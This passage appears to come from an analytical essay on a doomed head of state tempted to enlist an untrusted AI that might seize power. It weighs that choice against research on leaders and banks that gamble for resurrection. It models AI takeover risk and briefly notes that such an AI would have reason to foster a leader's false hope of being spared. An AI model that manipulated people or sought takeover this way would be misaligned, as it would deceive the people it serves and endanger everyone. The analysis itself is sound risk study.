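These calculations treat the figures as effects of the conflict itself, which may be wrong. A leader who already expects a coup may be more willing to attack a neighbour, and the coup that follows a defeat might have happened anyway. Goemans thought that accounting for this properly would require at least three linked equations, which the study did not attempt. Leaders seem unlikely to have chosen only wars they could safely lose, because defeat was associated with so many irregular removals.

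### Whether threatened leaders start wars

Showing that a gamble might help a leader doesn't show that leaders actually take such gambles. The theory of diversionary war holds that leaders in trouble at home start conflicts abroad. Researchers have tested it for decades, and one of them complained in 1987 that "so much common sense in theory found so little support in practice". Some studies find that unpopular governments behave more aggressively, and others find no such effect.

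*Peace through Insecurity*, a 2003 paper by Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans, is especially hard to reconcile with the theory. It allowed for the possibility that conflict and insecurity affect each other, and found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis. The following year, as Goemans reports, the two found that victory did not significantly lengthen a leader's time in office, which removes much of the supposed benefit of winning.

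Goemans argues that these studies mixed two very different groups of insecure leaders. A prime minister who expects to lose the next election has a comfortable retirement that a failed war could put at risk, while a dictator who expects a coup has much less to lose. If most insecure leaders are like the prime minister, the average insecure leader will be cautious even though some of the others are gambling. Chiozza and Goemans developed this argument in a 2011 book, *Leaders and International Conflict*.

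The results may also be weak because a diversionary war needs an enemy. Other states can see when a leader is in trouble and may avoid giving them an excuse to fight. If so, the history of war understates how often desperate leaders would gamble if they could. The president doesn't have to wait for an opportunity, because the AI has already made its offer.

Idi Amin's invasion of Tanzania in 1978 is the clearest case that Goemans describes. Uganda's economy was collapsing and Amin was purging his own inner circle. After the vice-president had a suspicious car accident, two elite regiments loyal to him rebelled. Amin crushed the revolt and sent soldiers after the survivors, who had fled across the border. Milton Obote, a former president in exile in Tanzania, called the invasion "a desperate measure" to rescue Amin from his failed plots against his own army. When Tanzanian troops retook the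 area, they found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers. There had been no fighting there, and the Tanzanian commanders concluded that the men had been executed as mutineers and left to look like battle casualties.

Obote was not a neutral witness, and Amin said instead that the troops had gone in to stop exiles from crossing into Uganda. Still, the sequence fits the theory well. Amin feared his own army, and he started a war in which most of the dead were other people and which gave him a chance to deal with that army.

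### When a small defeat is as bad as a large one

Leaders who are already losing a war face a different choice: they can settle now on poor terms or fight on. Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, sorted regimes into democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes. After a war, a leader could stay in power, lose it, or lose it and also be exiled, imprisoned or killed. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to suffer the last of these fates after a moderate defeat as well as a disastrous one.

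*War and Punishment* (Goemans, 2000) defines a mixed regime as one in which several groups compete for power while much of the population has no access to it. Even a modest defeat in war endangers the leader of such a regime, who has rivals strong enough to seize power and no reliable protection afterwards. A dictator can often repress the people angered by a defeat, and a democratic leader may lose office but can usually return safely to private life.

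Suppose, with invented numbers, that every leader values turning the war around at 1 and a disastrous defeat at 0. A modest defeat might be worth 0.9 to a dictator who would stay in power, 0.6 to a democratic leader who would retire, and 0.05 to a mixed-regime leader who would go to prison. If fighting on leads to either recovery or disaster, the dictator should continue only if the chance of recovery is above 90%, the democratic leader only if it is above 60%, and the mixed-regime leader if it is above 5%. The bottom of the S-shaped curve in Goemans and Fey's model is flat for a similar reason, although the leader in that model loses only office.

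This gives a prediction that can be tested without knowing what leaders were thinking, and Goemans found support for it. Wars that a mixed regime was losing lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides.

Goemans also traced the decisions of Germany, Russia, Britain and France during the First World War. The German and Russian governments kept fighting a war that, in Goemans's view, they knew they were losing. The fate their leaders expected after losing office could explain this, but the chance of losing office could not by itself. The German emperor ended the war in exile in the Netherlands, and Bolsheviks shot the Russian tsar.

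A correlation between mixed regimes and long wars could have other causes. Large interstate wars are rare, so a few exceptional ones can strongly influence the result. The regime labels are also debatable. Goemans and colleagues point out that "non-democracy" lumps together the Saudi monarchy, the Soviet Union and Mobutu's Zaire, which had little in common. Scores on a standard democracy scale barely changed when revolutions transformed Cuba and Iran. By 2008 Goemans was using five regime types instead of three. In those results, defeat also made irregular removal much more likely for autocrats, although they remained safer than mixed-regime leaders.

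The pattern may not carry over to civil wars. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, found that highly authoritarian regimes tend to have shorter civil wars and democracies longer ones. If fear of punishment were the main influence, democratic leaders should have been among the quickest to settle. The study found the most support for explanations based on the limits on what a government can concede, and the least for those based on its tolerance for the harm and expense of war. Knowing that the president runs a mixed regime therefore does little to help predict whether the president will gamble against rebels.

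A losing leader may also be able to blame someone else. If the leader replaces the foreign minister during a war, the new minister can open talks and the old one can take responsibility for the defeat. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that such replacements shortened interstate wars that ended in defeat. They concluded that leaders do not always have to keep fighting to avoid punishment at home.

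The study supports only half of that conclusion, because Quiroz Flores and colleagues tested whether a new minister brings a losing war to an end sooner but left open whether the leader then escapes punishment. A leader who has already decided to make peace may also appoint a new minister to carry out that decision, in which case the appointment didn't cause it. In any case, a minister's resignation seems unlikely to protect the president from rebels who shoot ministers.

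### Civil wars, blame and exile

Civil wars can last a long time even when nobody fears punishment. *Civil War Termination* (2013) describes a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. Once a rebel army disbands, the government can take back whatever it promised. The rebels know this, so they often have to fight until one side wins outright. States that make peace usually keep their armies and can defend the terms themselves. This helps explain why civil wars last much longer on average than interstate wars.

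Both sides face this commitment problem. If the president's army lays down its weapons in return for a promise of safety, nothing stops the rebels from breaking that promise. So a president who keeps fighting may be gambling because defeat means death, or may have no credible offer to accept. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to compare leaders who face similar commitment problems but different personal dangers.

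Prorok argues that leaders whom others hold responsible for a civil war are more likely to be punished for how it ends, and so have more reason to gamble for resurrection. A successor who inherits the same war can blame the previous leader and settle, even though the rebels' promises are no more reliable than before. The comparison is imperfect, since successors sometimes come to power because the army or the public wants peace, and they might settle sooner for that reason alone.

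Krcmaric (2014) uses a change in the risk that former rulers would be prosecuted abroad. For most of the twentieth century, a ruler with a terrible record could usually retire safely in another country. Amin did so in 1979, leaving without a last stand when Tanzanian troops and Ugandan dissidents marched on Kampala. Pinochet's arrest in October 1998, on a Spanish warrant for crimes committed under his rule in Chile, suggested that exile might no longer be safe. Only leaders responsible for atrocities had much reason to worry, however.

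If fear of punishment matters, these culpable leaders should have changed their behaviour after 1998 while other leaders carried on as before. Krcmaric found this pattern. Before 1998, culpability made no difference to whether leaders went into exile or how long civil conflicts lasted. Afterwards, culpable leaders were less likely to go into exile, and civil conflicts lasted longer when they were in power.

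This is better evidence than a simple comparison of cruel and mild rulers. Cruel rulers may well fight longer because they are stubborn or because their enemies hate them, but both were just as true before 1998. An alternative explanation would need another change at about the same time that affected culpable leaders in particular. One possible change is that fewer friendly governments were willing to shelter them, although the effect on a ruler seeking refuge would be much the same.

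The Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi shows what the change could mean. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for his arrest in June 2011, while he was fighting a rebellion. He stayed in Libya, and rebels killed him that October. But al-Assad and Hasina both found refuge in countries that do not belong to the court, so exile has become harder for such leaders but is still possible.

A less secure exile could change the president's decision about the AI. In the earlier example, exile was worth 0.25, which was better than the AI's 20% chance of saving the president. If the risk of arrest halves that value to 0.125, enlisting the AI becomes better than leaving when *k* is below 1.5 for a 5% takeover risk, or below 0.15 for a 50% risk. An international arrest warrant might thus push some leaders towards a fairly reliable AI, but few towards a very dangerous one.

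Many leaders who had reason to fear punishment left quietly. Goemans and colleagues list 56 transitions to democracy since 1974, and in most of them the outgoing ruler suffered no punishment within a year. The generals who had ruled Brazil, Uruguay and Turkey all left unpunished. Some of these rulers may have agreed to go because they had already secured their safety, in which case the list is little evidence of what they would have done without it. But it does show that a leader with a brutal record can lose power without being ruined.

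### Realistic values of *s* and *k*

The doomed leader in the worked cases had an *s* of 0.02, which is very low by historical standards. The leader lost office in some way in about 18% of the yearly records that Goemans used, so a typical leader's chance of lasting another year is above 0.8. The removal was irregular in a little over 4% of the records.

Even losing a war leaves *s* far above 0.02. An autocrat who starts and loses one has roughly a 76% chance of remaining in power after a year, because autocrats almost never leave by regular means. A mixed-regime leader in the same position has about a 62% chance, allowing for a small chance of regular exit. Both are far above the 20% chance of success that the AI offered the doomed leader.

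A much better AI might tempt these leaders. If a takeover is the only thing that can go wrong and *k* is 1, the mixed-regime leader should accept when the takeover risk is below about 19%, and the autocrat when it is below about 12%. The survival rates behind these thresholds already include the effects of whatever other gambles such leaders took, from purges to surprise attacks, so they are a fairer comparison for the AI than doing nothing.

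An *s* of 0.02 applies to the last weeks of a collapse, when the capital is about to fall. Yearly records are too coarse to show how many rulers survive such a moment. Survivors are also easy to overlook, because a leader who came within days of defeat and recovered looks the same in the data as one who had a quiet year. A president who thinks only of fallen rulers will underestimate *s* and be too willing to gamble.

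The record of leaders' fates also allows a rough estimate of *k*. If we keep the earlier ratings (power 100, retirement 80, execution 0, takeover −20) and add exile at 50 and prison at 20, irregular removal, with its usual mixture of fates, averages about 40. A takeover is about 60 points worse than that and staying in power about 60 points better, so *k* is close to 1. For a leader who expects a regular exit, the same method gives a *k* of about 4.

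As before, a doomed leader with a *k* of 1 refuses the AI at a 50% takeover risk and accepts it at 5%. If every exiled leader had gone to prison instead, *k* would fall to about 0.7, and the leader would still refuse a 50% risk, which becomes acceptable only when *k* falls to 0.36.

On the same ratings, a leader who expects either exile or execution gets below 0.36 only if he puts the chance of execution above about 76%. Fewer than one in five leaders removed by force died within the year. The president whose ministers have all been shot may well be in that minority, but a ruler who faces only a coup or a lost war usually is not.

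## Whether doomed leaders care about what comes after them

These estimates of *k* all use an invented rating of −20 for an AI takeover. A president who will probably die either way has little personal reason to prefer one outcome to the other, so the rating depends almost entirely on how much the president cares about other people or a cause.

On the scale where power is 100 and execution is 0, a doomed leader would refuse a 50% risk of AI takeover if they rated a takeover below −36. Caring about everyone else's future a little over a third as much as about living and ruling would be enough. To refuse a 5% risk, the leader would have to rate a takeover below −360, which requires ten times as much concern. A fairly ordinary conscience might therefore stop a leader from enlisting a very dangerous AI, but only an unusually strong one would stop the same leader if the AI were moderately dangerous.

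### What could raise or lower *k*

A president's children are an obvious reason to fear an AI takeover, but how strong a reason depends on where they are. If they are in the capital and the rebels will kill them, defeat is already terrible and *k* is small. If they are at school abroad, the rebels can't reach them but an AI takeover might, so *k* is larger. Getting the family out of the country could therefore make the president more careful about empowering the AI.

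Religion may give a condemned leader something to lose after death, and the founder of a political movement may value it more than their own life. A leader who wants to be admired in a hundred years also needs humanity to survive that long. But one who wants to be remembered for refusing to surrender may find the AI's offer attractive. A leader may also care about strangers for their own sake, though a president who has spent years ordering bombardments may care little about them.

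Hatred of the rebels can make *k* negative. If *k* is −0.5, the president ranks an AI takeover halfway between execution and staying in power. An AI with a 50% takeover risk and no chance of winning the war is worth 0.25 to the president, compared with 0.02 for fighting on. Contempt for the president's own people for failing to win could have a similar effect.

The president may also hope that the AI would spare them. Suppose the president rates a takeover at −20 if it kills them, and rates life under the AI 50 points above death. A 40% chance of being spared then brings *k* down to 0. An AI that wanted the deal would have strong reason to encourage this hope.

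Not believing in an AI takeover is a wishful estimate of *t*, but it has the same effect as a low *k*, and it may be most common among rulers who expect execution. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models a dictator who chooses how competent an adviser to appoint. A very competent adviser can tell when the opposition would win, and may then mislead the dictator and change sides. A less competent one stays loyal because he can't tell. Dictators who have repressed their opponents expect worse treatment if they fall, so they choose loyalty and get bad advice, even on matters where betrayal isn't a danger. A ruler who expects execution may therefore have no adviser who can explain what an AI takeover would mean.

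### Models in which leaders want only office

Many political scientists leave all these motives out of their theories. The best-known example is selectorate theory, which *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues) uses to explain why leaders who bring peace and prosperity often lose office while those who preside over war and misery keep it. An earlier article, *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002), sets out the mathematics.

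A leader in this theory needs a winning coalition of *W* people, drawn from a selectorate of *S* people who have some say in choosing leaders. Suppose the leader has $1,000 to spend, and spending it all on a public good would give everyone a benefit worth $20. If the coalition has 10 members, the leader can pay them $100 each, which they prefer to the public good. If it has 100 members, each would get only $10, so they prefer the public good. In this theory, leaders of large coalitions govern better because they need the coalition's support, regardless of their character.

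The leader's payoff for keeping office is

Ψ + *R* − *M*

where Ψ is the value of office itself, *R* is the money available and *M* is what the leader spends on keeping support. The payoff for losing office is 0, whatever happens to the country afterwards. If a takeover also counts only as losing office, *k* is 0, and a doomed leader should enlist any AI that offers better odds than the army does.

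Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that leaders need power to achieve any other political end, so even an idealist must first stay in office. This doesn't imply that leaders are selfish. They can spend whatever they don't need for staying in office as they like, and a speaker in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* mentions civic-minded projects and Swiss bank accounts. Putting political survival first is a sensible simplification for budgets and patronage, where keeping office rarely destroys what the leader wanted it for. Enlisting an untrusted AI to keep office might destroy it. An idealist who wants power to protect the country has no reason to keep it in a way that carries a 50% chance of losing the country for good.

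Goemans and Fey make the same assumption "for simplicity", and add in a note that leaders could also care about the war's outcome without much change to the results. That is plausible for gambles that leave the country's average outcome the same, but less so for gambles that lower it. The earlier gamble, for example, gained a losing leader one percentage point of safety and cut the country's average outcome from 0.40 to 0.06. A leader would refuse it if the difference between total defeat and total victory mattered to them just 5% as much as holding office. A little concern for the country can therefore rule out the gambles that harm it most, at least when they offer the leader only a small gain.

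Selectorate theory is more useful for predicting what the people around the president will do. If a challenger wins, a member of the old coalition has only a *W*/*S* chance of a place in the new one. That chance is tiny where a dozen generals rule and thousands of officers could replace them. The generals therefore have good reason to stay loyal and hand over the drone codes, which may leave the president's conscience as the only one that matters.

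### What leaders bring with them into office

Michael Horowitz (not the Horowitz who studied the length of civil wars) and Allan Stam built on the Archigos data to collect the life histories of more than 2,500 heads of state. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders* (2012), they compared leaders' backgrounds with the disputes and wars those leaders started, allowing for their country's power, its recent conflicts and how autocratic it was.

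Leaders who, like Kaiser Wilhelm II, had served in the military without seeing combat were 55% more likely to start a militarised dispute than leaders who had never served. Former rebels were 58% more likely to do so than leaders who had never been rebels. Combat veterans were no more aggressive than average, except in very autocratic regimes or those where civilians had little control over the army. Horowitz and Stam suggest that service makes people comfortable with force, while combat teaches them the harm it does. Only leaders who had served without seeing combat were clearly more likely to start full wars as well, so the rebel result may apply mainly to smaller disputes.

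The same research programme produced the book *Why Leaders Fight*, which combines many life experiences into a risk score for each leader. *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?* (Ellis, Stam and Horowitz, 2016) explains that a leader's score affects the chance of going to war much more in autocracies than in democracies, because fewer people can stop an autocrat.

These findings count against treating all doomed leaders alike, but they are only indirect evidence about *k*. Former rebels may start more disputes because they like risk or believe that violence works, and still care deeply about the country. They have also survived one gamble against long odds, which may make them too optimistic about *g*.

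Research on revolutionary leaders bears more directly on whom a leader cares about. The political scientist Jeff Colgan defined them as people who transformed their society by personally helping to overthrow or reject its main institutions. Kim (2016), in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, used Colgan's data for 1955 to 2004 and found that such leaders were more likely than others to begin a genocide or a mass killing of political opponents. Leaders who had seized power in other irregular ways, such as ordinary coups, were not clearly more likely to do so. The risk remained higher when revolutionaries had been in power for 10 to 25 years, so the chaos after a revolution can't be the whole explanation.

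The extra risk came only from revolutionaries whose ideology excluded some group from the people it was meant to serve. A leader can be ready to die for "the people" and still disregard millions of them. But a revolutionary who kills opponents expects the revolution to survive, and an AI takeover would end it. A ruler who wants to shape society for centuries might therefore dread a takeover far more than an ordinary dictator would, and see a lost war as a setback the next generation can reverse.

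Institutions still matter for these leaders. Colgan and Weeks (2014), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, found that revolutions led to more international conflict when they produced a personalist dictatorship, in which no strong institution can restrain or punish the leader. Colgan and Lucas (2017), in *Revolutionary Pathways*, tried to separate the effects of the leader from those of the revolution. They found that the upheaval briefly hurt economic growth, while the leader had a lasting effect on whether other states imposed sanctions. Van Orden (2019), in *The Foreign Policies of Revolutionary Leaders*, uses four case studies to explain such leaders' gambles by identity and emotion. If that is right, asking a besieged revolutionary to estimate *k* may miss most of the reasons for the gamble.

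### When the future is short

If leaders behave well only to keep their jobs, they should behave worse when they can't keep them. Term limits let researchers test this. Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder (2013), in *War and the Reelection Motive*, studied 48 democracies between 1976 and 2000 and found that leaders in their final permitted term were over 50% more likely to start a conflict. Recessions also made conflict more likely, but only when the leader could run again, which suggests some leaders use conflicts to win votes.

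*Term Limits, Leader Preferences, and Interstate Conflict* (Carter and Nordstrom 2017) found the opposite on average. Leaders who could not serve another term started fewer conflicts than those who could, but this held only for leaders with dovish preferences, not for hawkish ones. The two studies measure term limits differently and may never agree on the average, but the split between doves and hawks makes sense if leaders who no longer need to win an election are freer to do what they personally prefer. Zeigler and colleagues note that selectorate theory makes no precise prediction about final terms, because the coalition has become irrelevant. The theory is no more precise about a president whose coalition can no longer save anyone. A lame duck, however, can still expect a pension, a party and a memoir, and may behave well to protect them.

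Old age also shortens a leader's future. If having few years left made leaders careless about what came next, older leaders should start more conflicts. Horowitz and Stam found weak evidence of a small tendency to start more militarised disputes, with 30 extra years of age implying about 39% higher odds of starting one. They found no such tendency for wars. This is only mildly reassuring, because old leaders may have grandchildren whose future they care about, and most don't expect to die within weeks.

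Experiments are hard to apply to the president. When people repeatedly pay into a common pot in laboratory games, contributions usually fall as the last round approaches, though seldom to zero. Eva Jonas and colleagues reported in 2002 that pedestrians rated charities more highly when interviewed outside a funeral home than a few blocks away. In a second study, reminders of death increased gifts to an American charity but not to a foreign one. A large group of laboratories later failed to reproduce a classic result from the same line of research, so these effects may not be real. If they are, they suggest that thinking about death makes people more generous to their own side, which would do little for the rest of the world.

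### Leaders who had to choose

Biafra, which had broken away from Nigeria, was collapsing in January 1970. Its leader, Odumegwu Ojukwu, flew to Ivory Coast. His deputy, Philip Effiong, stayed and announced the surrender, saying that the bloodshed had to stop. Effiong had no firm assurance that the victors would spare him. They did, and the genocide that many Biafrans had expected after defeat did not happen.

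Emperor Hirohito told his ministers on 14 August 1945, according to people who were there, that he wanted to save the Japanese people whatever happened to him. This is weaker evidence that he cared about what came after him than it sounds, because the witnesses had reason to protect him, and four days earlier his government had offered to surrender only if he kept his powers as sovereign. He remained emperor until he died in 1989.

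Adolf Hitler, by contrast, ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining infrastructure in March 1945. He told his armaments minister, Albert Speer, at the time that if the war was lost the nation would be lost too, and that there was no need to preserve what Germans would need to survive because they had proved the weaker people. Speer is an unreliable witness to his own career, but he repeated these remarks in a letter to Hitler ten days later. A leader who thought like this might have a *k* of zero or less. Speer and other officials obstructed the order, which would have been harder if an AI had been carrying it out.

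These cases, which people remember because they are extreme or because the war was enormous, don't show that two in three leaders are decent. Histories may barely mention a ruler who surrendered early to spare a city, and may leave out one whom a guard shot before he could do something terrible. Effiong also differs from the president because, like the successors in Prorok's argument, he could end a war for which others carried most of the blame.

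### The patriot and the cynic

Love of country should often make *k* large. Suppose a patriotic president expects to be shot but believes that the nation will live on under the rebels. The president rates power at 100, defeat at 0, and a takeover that destroys the nation at −400. Then *k* is 4, and the president refuses the AI whether the takeover risk is 50% or 5%.

Now suppose the same president becomes convinced that the rebels will exterminate the nation. The value of defeat falls to −400. A takeover is only slightly worse, at −420, because it also harms the rest of the world. A takeover is therefore 20 points below defeat, while power is 500 points above it, so *k* is 0.04 and the president accepts at either level of risk. The president still cares about the country as much as before and has only changed their mind about what defeat would mean.

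A cynical leader in the same position, who cares about nobody else, might do less harm than the patriot if exile is possible, but is just as dangerous if it isn't. The cynic would choose exile, which is worth 0.25, over enlisting the AI. The patriot would rather enlist the AI, because on the new scale that is worth 0.18 even at a 50% takeover risk, while exile as the nation is destroyed is worth only 0.05.

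The German chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg seems to have moved from the first kind of patriotism towards the second. Goemans and Fey recount that in 1916 he opposed unrestricted submarine warfare as an all-or-nothing bet on Germany's existence. By January 1917 the generals had told him that Germany would probably lose without it. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, the generals asked what position he expected to be in that autumn if Germany had not used its submarines. He gave in. But a member of parliament had written in his diary that the chancellor would lose his post unless he yielded, so he had both patriotic and personal reasons to give in, and nobody can say which mattered more.

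Leaders can also confuse the nation with themselves. Goemans and Fey quote a historian who says many in Germany's ruling class considered losing their privileges at least as vital a threat as military defeat. A president who sincerely believes the country can't exist without its present government will make the same calculation as a patriot, although most of the country would disagree.

Fidel Castro came close to the president's position in October 1962, when he expected an American invasion of Cuba within days. He wrote to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded to occupy the island, the Soviet Union should eliminate the danger forever. Khrushchev took this as a proposal for a nuclear first strike, a reading Castro later disputed. Khrushchev, whose own country could survive backing down, replied that such a strike would have started a thermonuclear war in which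 Cuba would have burned first. That same week he had written to President Kennedy that he had been through two wars and knew how they rolled through cities and villages.

An offer of exile won't persuade a leader who thinks the way Castro seems to have thought that week. A believable promise to spare the population might, because it would raise the patriot's *k* from 0.04 back to 4. But the commitment problem makes any such promise from the rebels hard to believe.

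## The same gamble in failing banks and trading rooms

The owner of a failing bank is easier to study than a besieged ruler. The banker's stakes are mostly money, and the bank's financial records usually survive. A ruler's children, faith and patriotism make it hard to say how much the ruler still has to lose. Many more bankers than presidents have also faced ruin, and under different rules and supervisors, so researchers can compare those who gambled with those who held back.

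### How limited liability rewards a bad bet

The owners of a limited company can lose what they put into it, but they do not have to pay its debts with their own money. Suppose a bank has assets of 95 and debts of 100. If it closes today, the creditors get 95 and the owners get nothing. Suppose instead that the bank puts much of its money into a property scheme that is equally likely to leave it with assets of 115 or 75. The average is still 95, so this is a fair bet. The owners have an even chance of getting 15, which is worth 7.5 on average. The creditors get 100 if the scheme succeeds and 75 if it fails, an average of 87.5, so the owners' average gain comes entirely from the creditors.

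The owners should even accept a bet that loses money on average. If the scheme has a 20% chance of leaving assets of 115 and an 80% chance of leaving 70, the average falls to 79. A one-in-five chance of 15 is still worth 3 to the owners, who would otherwise get nothing. The creditors can expect 76 instead of 95, so they lose 19 while the owners gain 3. A sound bank with assets of 120 and the same debts would refuse this scheme, because it would cut the average value of the owners' stake from 20 to 8.

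The owners of the insolvent bank lose the same amount whether it fails owing 5 or 30, so in the terms of the president's lottery, their *k* is 0.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gave the classic account of this conflict between owners and lenders, and economists now call the owners' behaviour risk-shifting. Lenders who expect it charge more for their loans. In an example from Berg and Heider (2024), *Leverage and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, an owner has 10 and borrows 70 for a project. A safe project returns 80, and a risky one returns either 60 or 100 with equal chances. If the lenders ask for only 70 back, the owner makes 10 from the safe project and an average of 15 from the risky one, so the owner chooses the risky one. Lenders who expect this will demand 90, because if the project fails, bankruptcy costs take 10 of the 60 it returns and leave them with only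 50. The owner's average payoff then falls to 5.

The owner would promise to choose the safe project, but the lenders cannot hold the owner to it. This is another commitment problem, though here it at least makes gambling expensive. Insured depositors, however, have no reason to demand the 90, because the insurer will repay them whatever the bank does with their money.

### How insolvent thrifts stayed open

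According to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, 415 of the roughly 3,300 American thrifts were insolvent at the end of 1982, the year after interest rates peaked. A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent ones in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The thrifts' insurance fund had $6.3 billion, and the Reagan administration firmly opposed spending government cash on the problem.

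The regulators changed the rules instead. They cut the net worth required of a thrift from 5% of its insured deposits to 3%. They let thrifts that sold loans at a loss spread the loss over ten years and count the unrecorded part as an asset. The insurance fund also gave weak thrifts its own notes in exchange for certificates that the thrifts could count as net worth. Congress's auditor, the GAO, put the word "created" in quotation marks when it described the net worth from this exchange.

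Meanwhile, Congress raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account and abolished the ceilings on deposit interest. A failing thrift could now attract almost any amount of money by paying slightly higher interest than its competitors. New owners also needed little money of their own. Under the phase-in rules, an investor could start a thrift with $2 million and grow it to $1.3 billion in assets by the end of the first year.

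Waiting had some merit, since many traditional thrifts became profitable again when interest rates fell in 1983. But thrifts with no tangible net worth still controlled 35% of the industry's assets, and regulators let them grow along with the rest. Thrifts bought into casinos, ski resorts, fast-food franchises and windmill farms. The FDIC thinks loans to property developers probably did most of the damage. A developer who wanted $1 million for two years might receive a loan of $1.28 million, with the extra $280,000 covering the interest and the fee. The thrift paid itself out of its own loan, so even a worthless project looked healthy until the two years were up.

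These thrifts also pushed careful banks to take more risk. In Texas they bid up deposit rates by about half a percentage point for every bank in the state, including sound ones. Banks that lost borrowers to lax lenders began to copy their terms.

A total of 1,043 thrifts failed between 1986 and 1995. Curry and Shibut, in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, put the total cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion.

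### Gambling or looting?

This crisis is the textbook case of gambling for resurrection, but George Akerlof and Paul Romer, in *Looting* (1993), doubt that gambling explains most of what the worst thrifts did. A lender who hopes a loan will pay off has good reason to check the borrower, but many thrifts did not keep proper records of their loans, and some did not ask borrowers to fill in an application.

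In their alternative, *V* is what the thrift is really worth and *M* is the most that its owner can take out of it. The owner does best by running the business well if *M* is less than *V*, and by taking *M* and letting the thrift collapse if *M* is greater. Suppose a thrift is worth 5, but its owner could take out 8 if it reported high profits this year. The owner will make whatever loans produce those profits, even if the loans later lose 40. The owner does not need any luck, and the thrift does not have to be insolvent beforehand.

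Empire Savings and Loan of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983, and failed in March 1984. Its owners and a group of developers sold land back and forth at rising prices, which gave a friendly appraiser evidence that the land was valuable. Empire then lent against the appraisals. Regulations limited how much it could lend to one person, so it eventually paid finder's fees to anyone who could bring in another "developer" with a clean financial statement.

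Akerlof and Romer found that the thrifts where investigators most strongly suspected fraud cost the government $54 billion, a total that includes honest losses and failed gambles as well as theft. The economist Robert Hall, who commented on the paper when it appeared, complained that it described what happened at Empire without showing what the owners gained. Careless managers caught up in a lending frenzy might have produced the same losses. Gregory Mankiw, the other commentator, saw no need to choose between the explanations, because an owner who is gambling knows that the gamble may fail and would be wise to loot as well. He also thought it hard to tell afterwards whether a loan had been hopeless or just unlucky. The oil price halved in 1986, but if it had doubled, the Texas lenders might have been widely praised for their foresight.

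A president who acted like a looter would fly out with the central bank's gold before the rebels arrived and would have no use for an AI that might win the war. If many thrift owners were looters, the crisis is weaker evidence that people facing ruin take wild risks in the hope of recovery.

Comparing stock thrifts with mutual thrifts is more useful than the argument about motives. Shareholders owned the stock thrifts and could keep the profits. Depositors legally owned the mutual thrifts, and managers there could not easily profit from a lucky bet. Both kinds had the same regulator, but 26.8% of the stock thrifts failed between 1983 and 1988, compared with 8.1% of the mutuals. The stock thrifts' assets more than quadrupled between 1982 and 1987, while the mutuals' hardly grew.

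The second comparison is with savings banks, which held similar mortgages and suffered similar losses. The FDIC, which insured them, restricted what the weak ones could do and waited for interest rates to fall. Savings banks were about a quarter the size of the thrift industry, and rescuing them cost about $7 billion between 1981 and 1986.

Akerlof and Romer calculate that if every thrift had behaved like the mutuals after 1982, the cleanup would have cost slightly less than $60 billion in 1993 dollars, rather than $140 billion. On this estimate, more than half of the cost came from what stock thrifts did once they were free to grow. Some of the difference probably reflects who owned the stock thrifts, since the new rules attracted people who liked risk, including developers who wanted their own bank. Even so, the disaster required not only insolvency but also owners who could keep the winnings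 and supervisors who let them gamble.

### Putting off the loss in Japan

Japanese banks responded to ruin differently. After property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s, many of their largest borrowers could not repay. Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren reported in 2005 that firms in worse financial condition were more likely to receive additional credit, particularly from banks whose capital was close to the legal minimum. Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap (2008) classified firms as zombies if they paid less interest than even the safest borrowers should have paid. By the early 2000s, roughly 30% of the listed firms they studied were zombies. They also found that healthy companies in industries with many zombies invested less and hired fewer people.

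Suppose a construction firm owes a bank 20 and cannot pay the interest of 1. If the bank calls in the loan, it will recover 8 and must record a loss of 12, which is more than its capital of 10. So the bank lends the firm another 1, the firm pays it straight back as interest, and the bank's books show a sound loan of 21.

This postpones a loss without raising the risk much. The Japanese bank mainly wants to avoid taking the loss this year, whereas a gambler wants a wide spread of outcomes. Waiting can also be a gamble, since property prices might recover, but it usually brings the same loss later or a somewhat larger one. In the American crisis, officials postponed the loss, which gave thrift owners time to gamble.

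Governments in trouble have many ways to postpone ruin. They can print money to pay the army, or sign a ceasefire that neither side means to keep. These measures may do damage, but none of them risks an AI takeover. A president who can still delay ruin by another six months will probably do that before empowering an untrusted AI.

### How Nick Leeson lost £827 million

Nick Leeson was 25 when he began running futures trading in Singapore for Barings, London's oldest merchant bank. In July 1992 he opened account 88888, supposedly for minor trading errors, and began hiding losses in it. The Board of Banking Supervision, the Bank of England body that investigated Barings' collapse, later worked out what had happened in each period.

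| Period | Profit that Leeson reported | True result | Hidden loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 1992 | £1.2 million | −£2 million | £2 million |
| 1993 | £8.8 million | −£21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | −£185 million | £208 million |
| 1 January to 27 February 1995 | £18.6 million | −£619 million | £827 million |

In 1994 Leeson sold large numbers of options that would make money if the Tokyo stock market stayed calm and lose heavily if it moved sharply. On 17 January 1995 an earthquake devastated Kobe, and the following Monday the Nikkei index fell by more than 1,000 points. Leeson bought Nikkei futures on an enormous scale, betting that the index would recover, rather than closing his positions to limit the damage. He held about 60,000 contracts by the end, but the index kept falling. He fled Singapore on 23 February, Barings collapsed three days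 later, and the Dutch bank ING bought it for £1.

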